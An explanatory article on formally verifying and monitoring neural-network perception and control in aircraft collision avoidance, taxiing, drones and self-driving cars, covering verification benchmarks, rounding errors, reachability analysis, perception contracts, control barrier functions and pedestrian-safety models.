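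One benchmark in the competition does have inputs on the scale of a camera image, with about 1.2 million values. It is named after Collins Aerospace, but the competition's report doesn't describe what the network does. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties. Searching for a single failure is often possible on networks this large, but because all six properties were false, the benchmark doesn't show whether the tools could have proved a true one.

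A detector must also put its box in roughly the right place. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a method for proving this about a network that finds runways in images. The method takes bounds on the edges of the predicted box and calculates the smallest possible overlap with the correct box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together).

The calculation has the same weakness as the interval bounds in the hand-worked example. Suppose the correct box is 40 by 40 pixels and each edge of the predicted box could be off by up to 3 pixels. The shared area is then at least 34 × 34 = 1,156 square pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 46 × 46 = 2,116. If the verifier handles each step separately, it combines these two extremes:

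$$\frac{1{,}156}{1{,}600 + 2{,}116 - 1{,}156} \approx 0.45$$

This is below the usual limit of 0.5, so the proof fails. But the calculation uses widths of both 34 and 46 pixels for the predicted box, which can't have both at once. The true worst case is a box 34 pixels wide and high, with an overlap of 1,156/1,600, or about 0.72. *VerifIoU* compares the step-by-step calculation with one that bounds the whole formula at once, and finds the second better overall.

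The method handles a single box around a single runway. Many detectors propose hundreds of boxes and then discard those that overlap too much. *VerifIoU* leaves this step to future work, along with more widely used detectors such as YOLO. It also leaves two parts of the specification open, the distance at which a detection should be stable and how much the predicted box must overlap the true one.

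Some researchers have decided against attempting a proof for full-size detectors. *ROSAR* (2024) examines networks built on the YOLOX design that find objects in sonar images. It defines a robustness property much like the one in the competition, but describes proofs for networks of this size as infeasible in most cases. Instead, it measures how often deliberate attacks on the images succeed, which can falsify the property but not prove it.

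Another approach is to generate the images from a few numbers. In one competition benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four more numbers to vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, as many as ACAS Xu. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 properties, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. The pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels. The proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, so they don't apply to foggy scenes, for example, if it never generates fog.

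### Does the proof hold for the computer on board?

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a calculation can then change the answer:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

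Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked verifiers with networks that detect the order and precision of their own calculations and change their behaviour to match. Such a network can behave well in the verifier's analysis and badly on the computer that runs it. The attack worked on every verifier they tested. They conclude that a proof about a network's exact outputs doesn't guarantee anything about its outputs once it is deployed.

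Such a proof is indeed incomplete, but that doesn't make ordinary trained networks likely to fail in this way. Someone has to design the hidden switch, so the danger is greatest when a company uses a network from a source it doesn't trust. For other networks, an engineer can leave a margin for rounding errors. In the hand-worked example, $y$ never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.5, so rounding would have to add 0.5 to break the property. Rounding errors in such a small calculation are millions of times smaller than that.

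For a real network, the engineer would have to prove that the margin is larger than any rounding error on the aircraft's computer. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the rounded outputs take much more computation than guarantees about the exact ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, to work towards guarantees about the rounded outputs.

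Always running a network on the same software and hardware also helps, because its rounding then stays the same. The competition's organisers do this when they check counterexamples, and they put a counterexample in a separate category if it depends on an output difference of less than 0.0001. They acknowledge that a borderline case could still give a different result on another computer.

Verifiers round their own calculations too. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but its developers said this didn't guarantee a correct result. They suggested verifiers could produce proofs for a separate program to check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Checking these proofs would catch a verifier's mistakes, but the proofs would still have to account for rounding on the aircraft's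 computer.

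## Can the whole loop from camera to manoeuvre be verified?

A proof that two aircraft stay apart has to cover every advisory during the encounter, how the aircraft respond, and what the sensors measure after each manoeuvre. Researchers have proved safety over whole encounters for small networks that receive the intruder's exact position. They also have proofs for systems that use a camera, but only after replacing the camera and its surroundings with simpler models. Most of the work on camera systems concerns taxiing, landing and ground vehicles, not detecting other aircraft in flight.

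### When the intruder's position is known

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) verified two sets of small networks inspired by early versions of ACAS X. One set advises the ownship to climb or descend, and the other advises it to turn. For each second of an encounter, the method computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the two aircraft could be in under stated limits on their motion.

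For the climb-and-descend networks, a state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's vertical speed and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The researchers divided these states into 653,600 small cells. A verifier then determined every advisory each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million checks but only 5.5 hours of processor time.

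The calculation starts with every cell that has 40 seconds left and moves forward one second at a time. Suppose that in one cell the intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, which is flying level or descending at up to 5 feet per second. If the network advises a descent, the ownship accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, and a second later the intruder is 206 to 221 feet above it. If the network could also advise "clear of conflict" somewhere in the cell, the ownship may accelerate up or down at up to 3 feet per second squared, and the gap could be from 198.5 to 216.5 feet. The method marks every cell that overlaps either range as reachable, which makes four cells if each is 10 feet high.

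Each step adds some states that real aircraft couldn't reach, because the method treats a whole cell as reachable even if only part of it is. The method can therefore overestimate the reachable set but not underestimate it. If the set never includes a near mid-air collision (NMAC), none can happen within the stated limits. If it does include one, the NMAC may be possible for real aircraft or may appear only because of the added states.

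The climb-and-descend networks passed, with the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically when the countdown reached zero. The aircraft might then continue flying close together, so the analysis continued until the reachable set stopped changing, 29 seconds later, which extends the proof to all later times.

They also tested how closely the pilot has to follow the advisories. When they let the ownship's acceleration differ from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, the proven separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the NMAC limit. At 6 feet per second squared, the proof failed. It also failed if the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The network might advise a descent while the ownship was still climbing on an older advisory, then reverse its advice repeatedly. With a rule against more than one reversal, the proof succeeded again.

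Verifying the turning networks took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guaranteed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only if the ownship turned at exactly the assumed rates and the intruder flew perfectly straight. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily, the proof held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, whereas a standard-rate turn is 3 degrees per second. The proof also assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second for the two aircraft, and initial attempts with equal speeds failed. In general, the method can't guarantee safety against an intruder as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship.

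Finally, the researchers allowed the intruder's measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of its distance. Verification took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells the turning networks could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the ownship might alternate between them until the aircraft met. Penalising reversals might fix this too. But a 5% error is small for a camera that estimates distance from a few pixels, and the analysis still assumed that the system always detects the intruder.

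### What can stand in for a camera?

Dividing the inputs into cells doesn't work for images. An image of only 8 by 16 pixels has 128 values, and splitting each value into ten ranges would produce $10^{128}$ cells. Researchers therefore replace the camera, and sometimes the network behind it, with a simpler model. The table lists four such models.

| Model | What researchers prove with it | What they have to assume |
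|---|---|---|
| A network that generates images | The vehicle is safe for every image that this network can generate | The generated images cover what a real camera would record |
| A table of error probabilities | The probability that the vehicle becomes unsafe | Future images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images |
| A limit on the perception error | The vehicle is safe as long as errors stay within the limit | The real errors do stay within it |
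| Separate statistical error limits for different states | The vehicle stays in the reachable set with a chosen probability | Future runs resemble the recorded ones |

### A network that draws the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A fixed formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

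The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels. They used these to train a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other classifies images as generated or original. Training them against each other improves both. The trained generator takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that vary other features, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

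Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has four inputs, few enough that its input space can be divided into cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce.

If the generator produces too few different images, the proof becomes easier but less useful, because the steering network faces fewer situations. The researchers had to train a smaller copy of the generator that the verifier could handle, and one of their two attempts showed signs of this problem. They therefore measured how close the generator could come to each training image. This test can reveal missing variety, but not conditions that the training images also lack, such as snow or a different runway.

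The same test would work badly for distant aircraft, because a generator that never drew the aircraft could still score very well. Suppose an intruder covers 56 pixels of a ViSafe image and is 40 grey levels darker than the sky. Katz and colleagues compare images by taking the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. By that measure, removing the intruder changes the image by $\sqrt{56} \times 40 \approx 300$, while brightening every pixel by a single grey level changes it by about 1,120.

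Engineers can also specify the geometry of the camera and the scene exactly, instead of learning it from examples. Mitra and colleagues describe an analysis of a simulated road built from triangles, which took about an hour for scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. A later version handles larger scenes, but real streets and skies also have haze, glare and reflections that simple geometry leaves out. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described generative networks as the state of the art, and reported no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

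### Error probabilities from 11,108 images

Another approach leaves out images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) examined TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that also guides an aircraft along a centreline. They divided the aircraft's heading into three ranges, numbered 0 to 2, and counted how often the network picked each range on 11,108 labelled images.

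| True range | Network picks 0 | Network picks 1 | Network picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These percentages and a similar table for distance from the centreline replace both the camera and the network. The researchers combined them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

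Suppose an aircraft in range 2 turns too far if the network picks the wrong range twice in a row. The network is wrong 48.4% of the time in that range, so the chance of this happening is $0.484^2$, or about 23%. The program adds up the probabilities of all such sequences. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's size, so the method works for networks far too large for the proofs in the previous section.

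However, multiplying 0.484 by itself is correct only if the two errors are independent. As with aircraft detectors, a shared cause would make long runs of errors more likely than the model predicts. Worn paint is one example.

The table's one zero is also uncertain. The network never confused range 1 with range 2 in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of 0.14% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues account for the limited number of images by calculating a confidence interval for the final probability. The interval doesn't account for a change in conditions, and they state that their analysis assumes the test images are representative and the mix of conditions stays the same.

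The method could be adapted to aircraft detection. Mitra and colleagues describe a version for object detectors that uses separate tables for different distances, which suits a detector that misses distant aircraft more often than near ones. An engineer would also need separate tables for intruders above and below the horizon and for hazy and clear days, with enough labelled images for each combination.

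### Perception contracts

If a car's speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can obey the limit by keeping the needle 5 below it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* uses this comparison to explain *perception contracts*, an approach developed by Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois. A perception contract states how far a network's estimate may be from the truth. In its simplest form it is

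$$|s_{\text{est}} - s| \le r$$

where $s$ is the true state, $s_{\text{est}}$ is the network's estimate and $r$ is the largest permitted error. More elaborate contracts permit different errors in different states.

Engineers then use established methods for systems without neural networks to prove that the vehicle stays safe whenever the network meets the contract. Separately, they collect images with known true states and check how often the network meets it. This check gives statistical evidence rather than a proof, because a contract compares the network's output with the real world, not with the pixels of an image.

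Suppose a drone has to start its manoeuvre before an intruder is within 400 metres, and a contract limits errors in estimated distance to 20% of the true distance. The drone can start when the estimate falls to 480 metres. At a true distance of 400 metres the estimate is at most 480, so the drone always starts in time. But it may also start when the intruder is still 600 metres away, since the estimate could already be 480. A looser contract is easier for the network to meet but causes more early manoeuvres.

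This contract doesn't cover a missed intruder, because there is no estimate to compare with the true distance. It would need a different requirement, such as a limit on how many images in a row the detector may miss once an intruder is within 800 metres. The proof about the manoeuvre would then be fairly easy, but the detector might never meet that requirement for intruders below the horizon.

Contracts can also help define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers begin with a wide range of conditions and look for a contract that the network meets and that keeps the vehicle safe. If they can't find one, they remove some conditions and try again. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. According to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra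 Nevada was testing the approach in early 2024 for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing at that time planned to try it on an experimental aircraft.

### Different error limits for different places

A single error limit has to cover the network's largest errors across all states, which can make the reachable set too large to prove anything. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each. It uses conformal prediction, which turns the errors in recorded runs into a limit that holds with a chosen probability.

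The researchers tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and another uses the estimate to choose the thrust. The researchers blurred the images, which caused much larger errors at some positions than at others. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each. An optimisation program used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 runs were used to set the error limits, and the remaining 2,000 were used for testing.

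The aim was for at least 95% of runs to stay within the reachable set for all 90 steps. The comparison method sets a separate error limit for each time step instead of each region. The table gives the width of the reachable set summed over all steps, so smaller is better.

| Method | Total width | Widest single step | Computing time | Test runs within the error limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
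| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Limits by time step | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the total width was 21% smaller than with limits by time step, but the calculation took five times as long. Much of the extra time comes from reachable sets that overlap several regions, because the program has to follow each case separately. With only two regions, the results were much worse than with limits by time step, so the method depends on separating easy positions from hard ones. For an aircraft detector, the horizon would be an obvious place for a boundary.

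The guarantee covers new runs with the same blur, since the researchers blurred the images used to set the limits as well as those used for testing. It doesn't cover kinds of blur absent from the recordings. A 95% guarantee allows one run in twenty to leave the reachable set. Raising it to 99.9999% would take at least a million recorded runs, and more if there are several regions, because the regions share the permitted failure probability. If engineers change the controller, they have to record new runs, because the car will visit different positions.

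### Control barrier functions

All of these methods analyse a vehicle before it operates. ViSafe also has a safeguard that works during the flight. It checks every planned command against a *control barrier function*, a formula $h$ that is negative or zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The simplest choice for two aircraft is

$$h = d_{\min} - d$$

where $d$ is the distance between them and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The safeguard permits only commands for which

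$$\frac{dh}{dt} \le -\lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. In a safe state the right-hand side is zero or positive, so $h$ may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

Suppose a drone flies towards a stationary balloon, $d_{\min}$ is 50 metres and $\lambda$ is 0.2. At 150 metres, $h$ is −100, so the drone may approach at up to 20 metres per second. The limit falls to 10 metres per second at 100 metres, and to 2 metres per second at 60 metres. The distance shrinks towards 50 metres but never falls below it.

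A filter applies this condition to the autopilot's planned command $u_{\text{plan}}$ by solving a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{plan}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \le -\lambda h, \quad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

If the planned command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it. If the plan is to fly straight but the condition requires a left turn of at least 3 degrees per second, the filter commands a left turn of exactly 3 degrees per second.

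A real drone can't change its speed instantly as the one in the balloon example does. ViSafe's commands change its acceleration and turn rate, which affect the distance only after a delay. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include the rate at which the distance is changing, $\dot d$:

$$h = c + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot d$$

The parameters are $c = 0.01$, $n = 0.3$, $k = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. When the aircraft approach each other, $\dot d$ is negative, so a faster approach raises $h$ and makes the filter act earlier.

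The mathematical guarantee is that a drone starting in a safe state, with $h \le 0$, stays safe if it can carry out the commands and the intruder keeps its speed and heading. But ViSafe may detect the intruder too late for the drone to start in a safe state. Suppose the minimum distance is 40 metres and ViSafe's six-rotor intruder approaches head-on at 20 metres per second. Then $h$, calculated in metres and seconds, reaches zero at about 667 metres. ViSafe tracks that intruder reliably only from 287 metres, where $h$ is already about 1.6. The filter can still steer the drone away, and often did in flight, but the guarantee doesn't apply to an encounter that begins with $h$ above zero. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that relying on vision shortens the time for avoidance and can compromise the guarantee.

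If ViSafe has no track, it has no values for $d$ or $\dot d$, so the filter stays inactive and the planned command goes through unchanged, even if the drone is about to hit something. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the formal guarantee requires perception that is always accurate, with "no false negatives". Missing tracks are largely why ViSafe prevented so few violations when the intruder was below the horizon.

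Some versions of the filter add a safety margin to allow for inaccurate measurements. Mitra and colleagues describe one that sets the margin using conformal prediction. Its developers could guarantee 75% safety for a simulated racing car with a noisy laser scanner. However, a margin can't help with an intruder that has no estimated position.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can search for failures instead. *Adaptive stress testing* does this in a simulator by choosing the random events in each encounter, such as gusts, turns by the intruder and errors by the detector. A learning algorithm scores every attempt and uses the scores to choose the next events. A sequence scores well if it ends in a failure and if its events are likely, so the search tries to maximise

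$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)$$

over the sequences that end in failure, where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of event $x_t$ at step $t$. Without this sum, the search might mostly produce freak accidents that engineers would rightly ignore.

The search's result depends on the probabilities it is given. Suppose a drone fails if the intruder turns sharply towards it, which happens once in 1,000 encounters, and the detector also misses one image, which has a probability of 0.4. Together these have a probability of 1 in 2,500. Suppose the drone also fails if the detector misses ten images in a row. If the misses are independent, this has a probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, so the search would report the turn with one missed image as the more likely failure. But if the detector has a 0.8 probability of missing an image after missing the previous one, ten misses in a row happen about once in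 19 encounters and are by far the more likely failure.

Before Katz and colleagues verified the steering network for the taxiing aircraft, researchers used adaptive stress testing on it, adding small disturbances to the simulated images. Katz and colleagues report that this testing found sequences that could make the network guide the aircraft off the runway. The later proof that the aircraft stays on the runway is consistent with this finding because it covers only images from the generator, without added noise. The stress testing did not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks, which a generator can represent.

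Searching through images is slow when the network is large, so researchers also analyse the controller and the detector separately. They first replace the detector with a simple approximation and find the situations in which a wrong output would make a safe outcome unsafe. They then search only those situations for images that fool the real detector.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, for instance, needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. As in the training method of Corso and colleagues, misses matter most when the car has just enough room left to stop, so the search can concentrate on people slightly more than 29 metres away. Mitra and colleagues report that this method has found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

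### When the real sky differs from the model

A modest mistake in an error model can greatly change the result. With the false-alarm filter off, AirTrack's recall would be about 0.58 on Amazon's mix of aircraft and 0.38 on aircraft below the horizon. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.42^{10}$, or about 1 in 5,900, for the mix and $0.62^{10}$, or about 1 in 120, for aircraft below the horizon. An engineer who used the recall for the mix to verify a drone that mostly meets low-flying traffic would underestimate the chance of ten misses in a row by a factor of about 50, even before allowing for misses that share a cause.

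Error models often come from simulated data, because labelled images from real flights are expensive. Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees built on such data hold only while the system stays within a narrow range of conditions. They also point out that companies keep retraining their networks, and that it is still an open question how to carry a proof from one version to the next.

*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reduces the dependence on earlier data by doing part of the analysis while the vehicle is running. The method calculates from the current image how far a disturbance of limited size could shift the network's estimate, then uses that range to compute where the vehicle could go next. But it assumes that the network is exactly right when the image is undisturbed. If the detector misses an intruder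 in an undisturbed image, the calculation starts from the wrong state.

### What monitors can notice

A runtime monitor can warn that a guarantee's assumptions may no longer hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that identify images on which it is probably reliable, and 82.1% of their images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time. Stopping is usually safe for an aircraft on a taxiway, but a drone that hovers because its camera has become unreliable can still be hit.

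Another monitor for TaxiNet checks the network's estimates instead of its images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out which sequences of estimates are compatible with safe taxiing, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual sequence is not one of them. Unlike a perception contract, this check doesn't require the true state. But a monitor of this kind couldn't detect an intruder that the aircraft detector keeps missing, because it relies on the detector's output.

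Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, present a monitor that does not need state estimates. It uses the most recent images to predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe over the next time steps. They calibrate the monitor so that these probabilities match how often the vehicle does stay safe, and it adapts when the images start to differ from its training images. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated balancing pole and small physical cars. In all three tasks the approaching danger, such as the edge of the track, is visible in the images. A monitor of this kind could have as much trouble as the detector with an intruder that spans only a few faint pixels.

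Monitoring the conditions of the flight avoids that difficulty. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that takes a formal description of the operational design domain and learns to tell whether the vehicle is about to leave that domain, using quantities the vehicle can measure. Researchers have demonstrated this for automated taxiing and landing. A delivery drone could measure haze, and could use its altitude and a terrain map to estimate how much of the nearby traffic would appear against the ground. If that share were too high, the drone could change altitude or turn back without first having to detect any aircraft. Engineers would first have to find out which conditions cause misses, and a monitor can't warn about a condition that nobody has thought to measure.

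## Can a vehicle be kept safe without knowing what people intend?

A car can measure where a pedestrian is and how fast she is moving, but not what she means to do. Engineers can plan without that knowledge either by preparing for every movement she could make, or by using a forecast and adding a margin based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Preparing for every movement gives the firmer guarantee, but it often makes the car drive very slowly. Adding a margin allows more normal driving, but its guarantee holds only on average over many people, and it can fail when people react to the car. Neither method works for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

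### Everywhere a person could be

If a person can move in any direction at speeds up to $v_p$, the places she could be after time $t$, called her reachable set, form a circle of radius $v_p t$ around her current position. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives a speed limit of 2 metres per second, which safety engineers use around industrial machines and which comes from the standard ISO 13855.

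A vehicle can't change speed or direction at once, so its reachable set has to be built up in short time steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) uses the rule

$$R_i = (A\,R_{i-1} \oplus B\,U) \cap X$$

Here $R_{i-1}$ contains every position and speed the vehicle could have had one step earlier. $A$ moves each of them forward by one step, $U$ contains every acceleration the driver could choose, and $B$ converts those accelerations into changes of position and speed. The symbol $\oplus$ combines every earlier state with every acceleration, and $\cap\,X$ removes results that break a stated limit, such as a top speed. The planner then enlarges the set by the size of the vehicle.

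A car only needs to be able to stop in time at every moment, not to stay clear of these sets for its whole journey. Thumm and colleagues use SARA shield, a safety program for robot arms that works this way. Before each step, the program checks whether the arm could take that step and then stop before entering any space the person could have reached. If so, the arm takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the stop that the program verified one step earlier. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a verified stop available.

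This works well for an arm that can stop in a fraction of a second. A car takes much longer. At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

$$t = 0.5 + \frac{13.4}{6} \approx 2.7 \text{ s}, \qquad d = 13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 22 \text{ m}$$

In 2.7 seconds, a person walking at 2 metres per second covers about 5.5 metres. The car can therefore keep its speed only if everyone ahead is at least 5.5 metres from its path. For someone standing $y$ metres from the path, the highest permitted speed is $6\,(y/2 - 0.5)$ metres per second.

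| Person's distance from the car's path | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 5 km/h |
| 2 m | 11 km/h |
| 3 m | 22 km/h |
| 4 m | 32 km/h |
| 5.5 m | 49 km/h |

On most city streets, nearly everyone on the nearer pavement is within 5.5 metres of the passing cars, so the strict rule would slow the car for almost all of them. Parked vehicles would slow it further, because a child could be standing behind any of them. If the child could emerge 1.5 metres from the car's path, the car would have to pass the whole row at walking pace. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes one pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose worst-case reachable set holds up two self-driving cars at once.

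Even this rule doesn't cover the worst case, because people can run. At 4 metres per second, a pedestrian covers 11 metres while the car stops. Someone always has to choose the maximum pedestrian speed to assume, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who moves faster.

Aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. A light aircraft at 60 metres per second that makes only standard-rate turns can be up to 154 metres to either side of its straight path after ten seconds. Amazon's delivery drone moves a few tens of metres sideways in an avoidance manoeuvre, so it can't leave the area the aircraft could reach by turning. It would have to climb or descend, which the other pilot can also do.

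### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Human drivers don't prepare for everything either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't stop the surrounding cars from hitting it, and could rule out such a crash only by staying parked. The paper, written by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes the more modest aim that a self-driving car should never *cause* a crash.

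*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules: don't run into the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule sets a minimum following distance. In the worst case it allows for, the front car brakes hard without warning, and the rear car is still accelerating when this happens. The rear car then brakes after its response time $\rho$. The gap must be at least

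$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time if it accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$. The third is its braking distance at $a_{\text{brake}}$, the weakest braking it promises to apply. The last is the distance the front car covers if it brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

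The table gives the distance for two cars at the same speed, using the illustrative values $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a_{\text{acc}} = 2$ and $a_{\text{brake}} = 6$ metres per second squared.

| Hardest braking allowed for | Distance at 13.4 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 13 m | 39 m |
| 10 m/s² | 15 m | 50 m |
| No limit | 24 m | 95 m |

With no limit on how hard the front car is assumed to brake, the rear car has to treat it as stationary. At motorway speed this means a gap of 95 metres, which other drivers would keep filling. A limit shortens the gap but doesn't cover harder braking. If the rule allows for braking of up to 8 metres per second squared and the front car brakes at 10, the 13-metre gap is about 2 metres too short in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

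The proof is simple. If the front car slows and the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is long enough again or the rear car has stopped. The gap was just long enough at the start, so the rear car can't hit the front one. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to the minimum, so it covers the whole drive. The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation short in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the following-distance rule.

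According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), planning for the worst case in this way removes the need to estimate road users' intentions. This is true of following distance, since the car doesn't need to know why the driver ahead might brake. However, the rule relies instead on an assumption about how the other driver will behave, which may be wrong.

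The method also needs a forecast when another driver breaks the rules. If a car keeps drifting into the self-driving car's lane, the fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre. To plan it, the method assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or brake to a standstill if it is already slowing. The Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas acted on a similar forecast. It predicted that an approaching car would continue forward, but the other driver stopped.

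### Smaller sets and what they leave out

Traffic rules can shrink a reachable set considerably. The planner in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) computes everywhere another vehicle could go if it obeys them. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first computes the full set, then keeps only the places the other vehicle could reach legally. Where a sign bans overtaking, for example, it removes the stretch of lane just beyond a slow lorry, because a car behind the lorry is allowed to be there but could get there only by overtaking.

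A safety guarantee that assumes people follow traffic rules doesn't cover anyone who breaks them, such as a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did.

Another remedy is to base the set on how someone has been behaving. The forced-merging planner estimates which accelerations a particular driver is likely to use and puts only those into $U$. For example, if a driver at 30 metres per second could brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3, her possible positions after three seconds span about 50 metres. If she has so far kept within 1 metre per second squared either way, the positions predicted from that range span only 9 metres. But if she then brakes at 8 for the full three seconds, she ends up more than 30 metres behind all of them.

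*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* uses recorded movements to compute a smaller set of positions a pedestrian could reach for each type of behaviour. The car then has to identify the right type. It uses a small set for a woman waiting at the kerb, and if she starts to cross, it may switch to a larger set too late to stop.

A planner can also monitor how reliable its forecast is. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier planners that model a person's intention and use Bayesian inference to estimate the model's reliability. When the person does something unexpected, that estimate falls and the planner allows for a wider range of movements.

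Suppose the planner is 90% sure of a model that gives her a 99% chance of staying at the kerb for the next half second. If the model is wrong, either outcome is equally likely. When she steps forward, the planner's trust in the model falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 15\%$$

The correction is large, but it comes only after she has moved, and a car at 13.4 metres per second travels 6.7 metres in that half second. If she had stood still for a long time beforehand, the planner would have assigned the model even higher confidence and taken longer to change its forecast. Lindemann and colleagues also object that these planners offer no valid safety guarantee without strong assumptions about how people behave.

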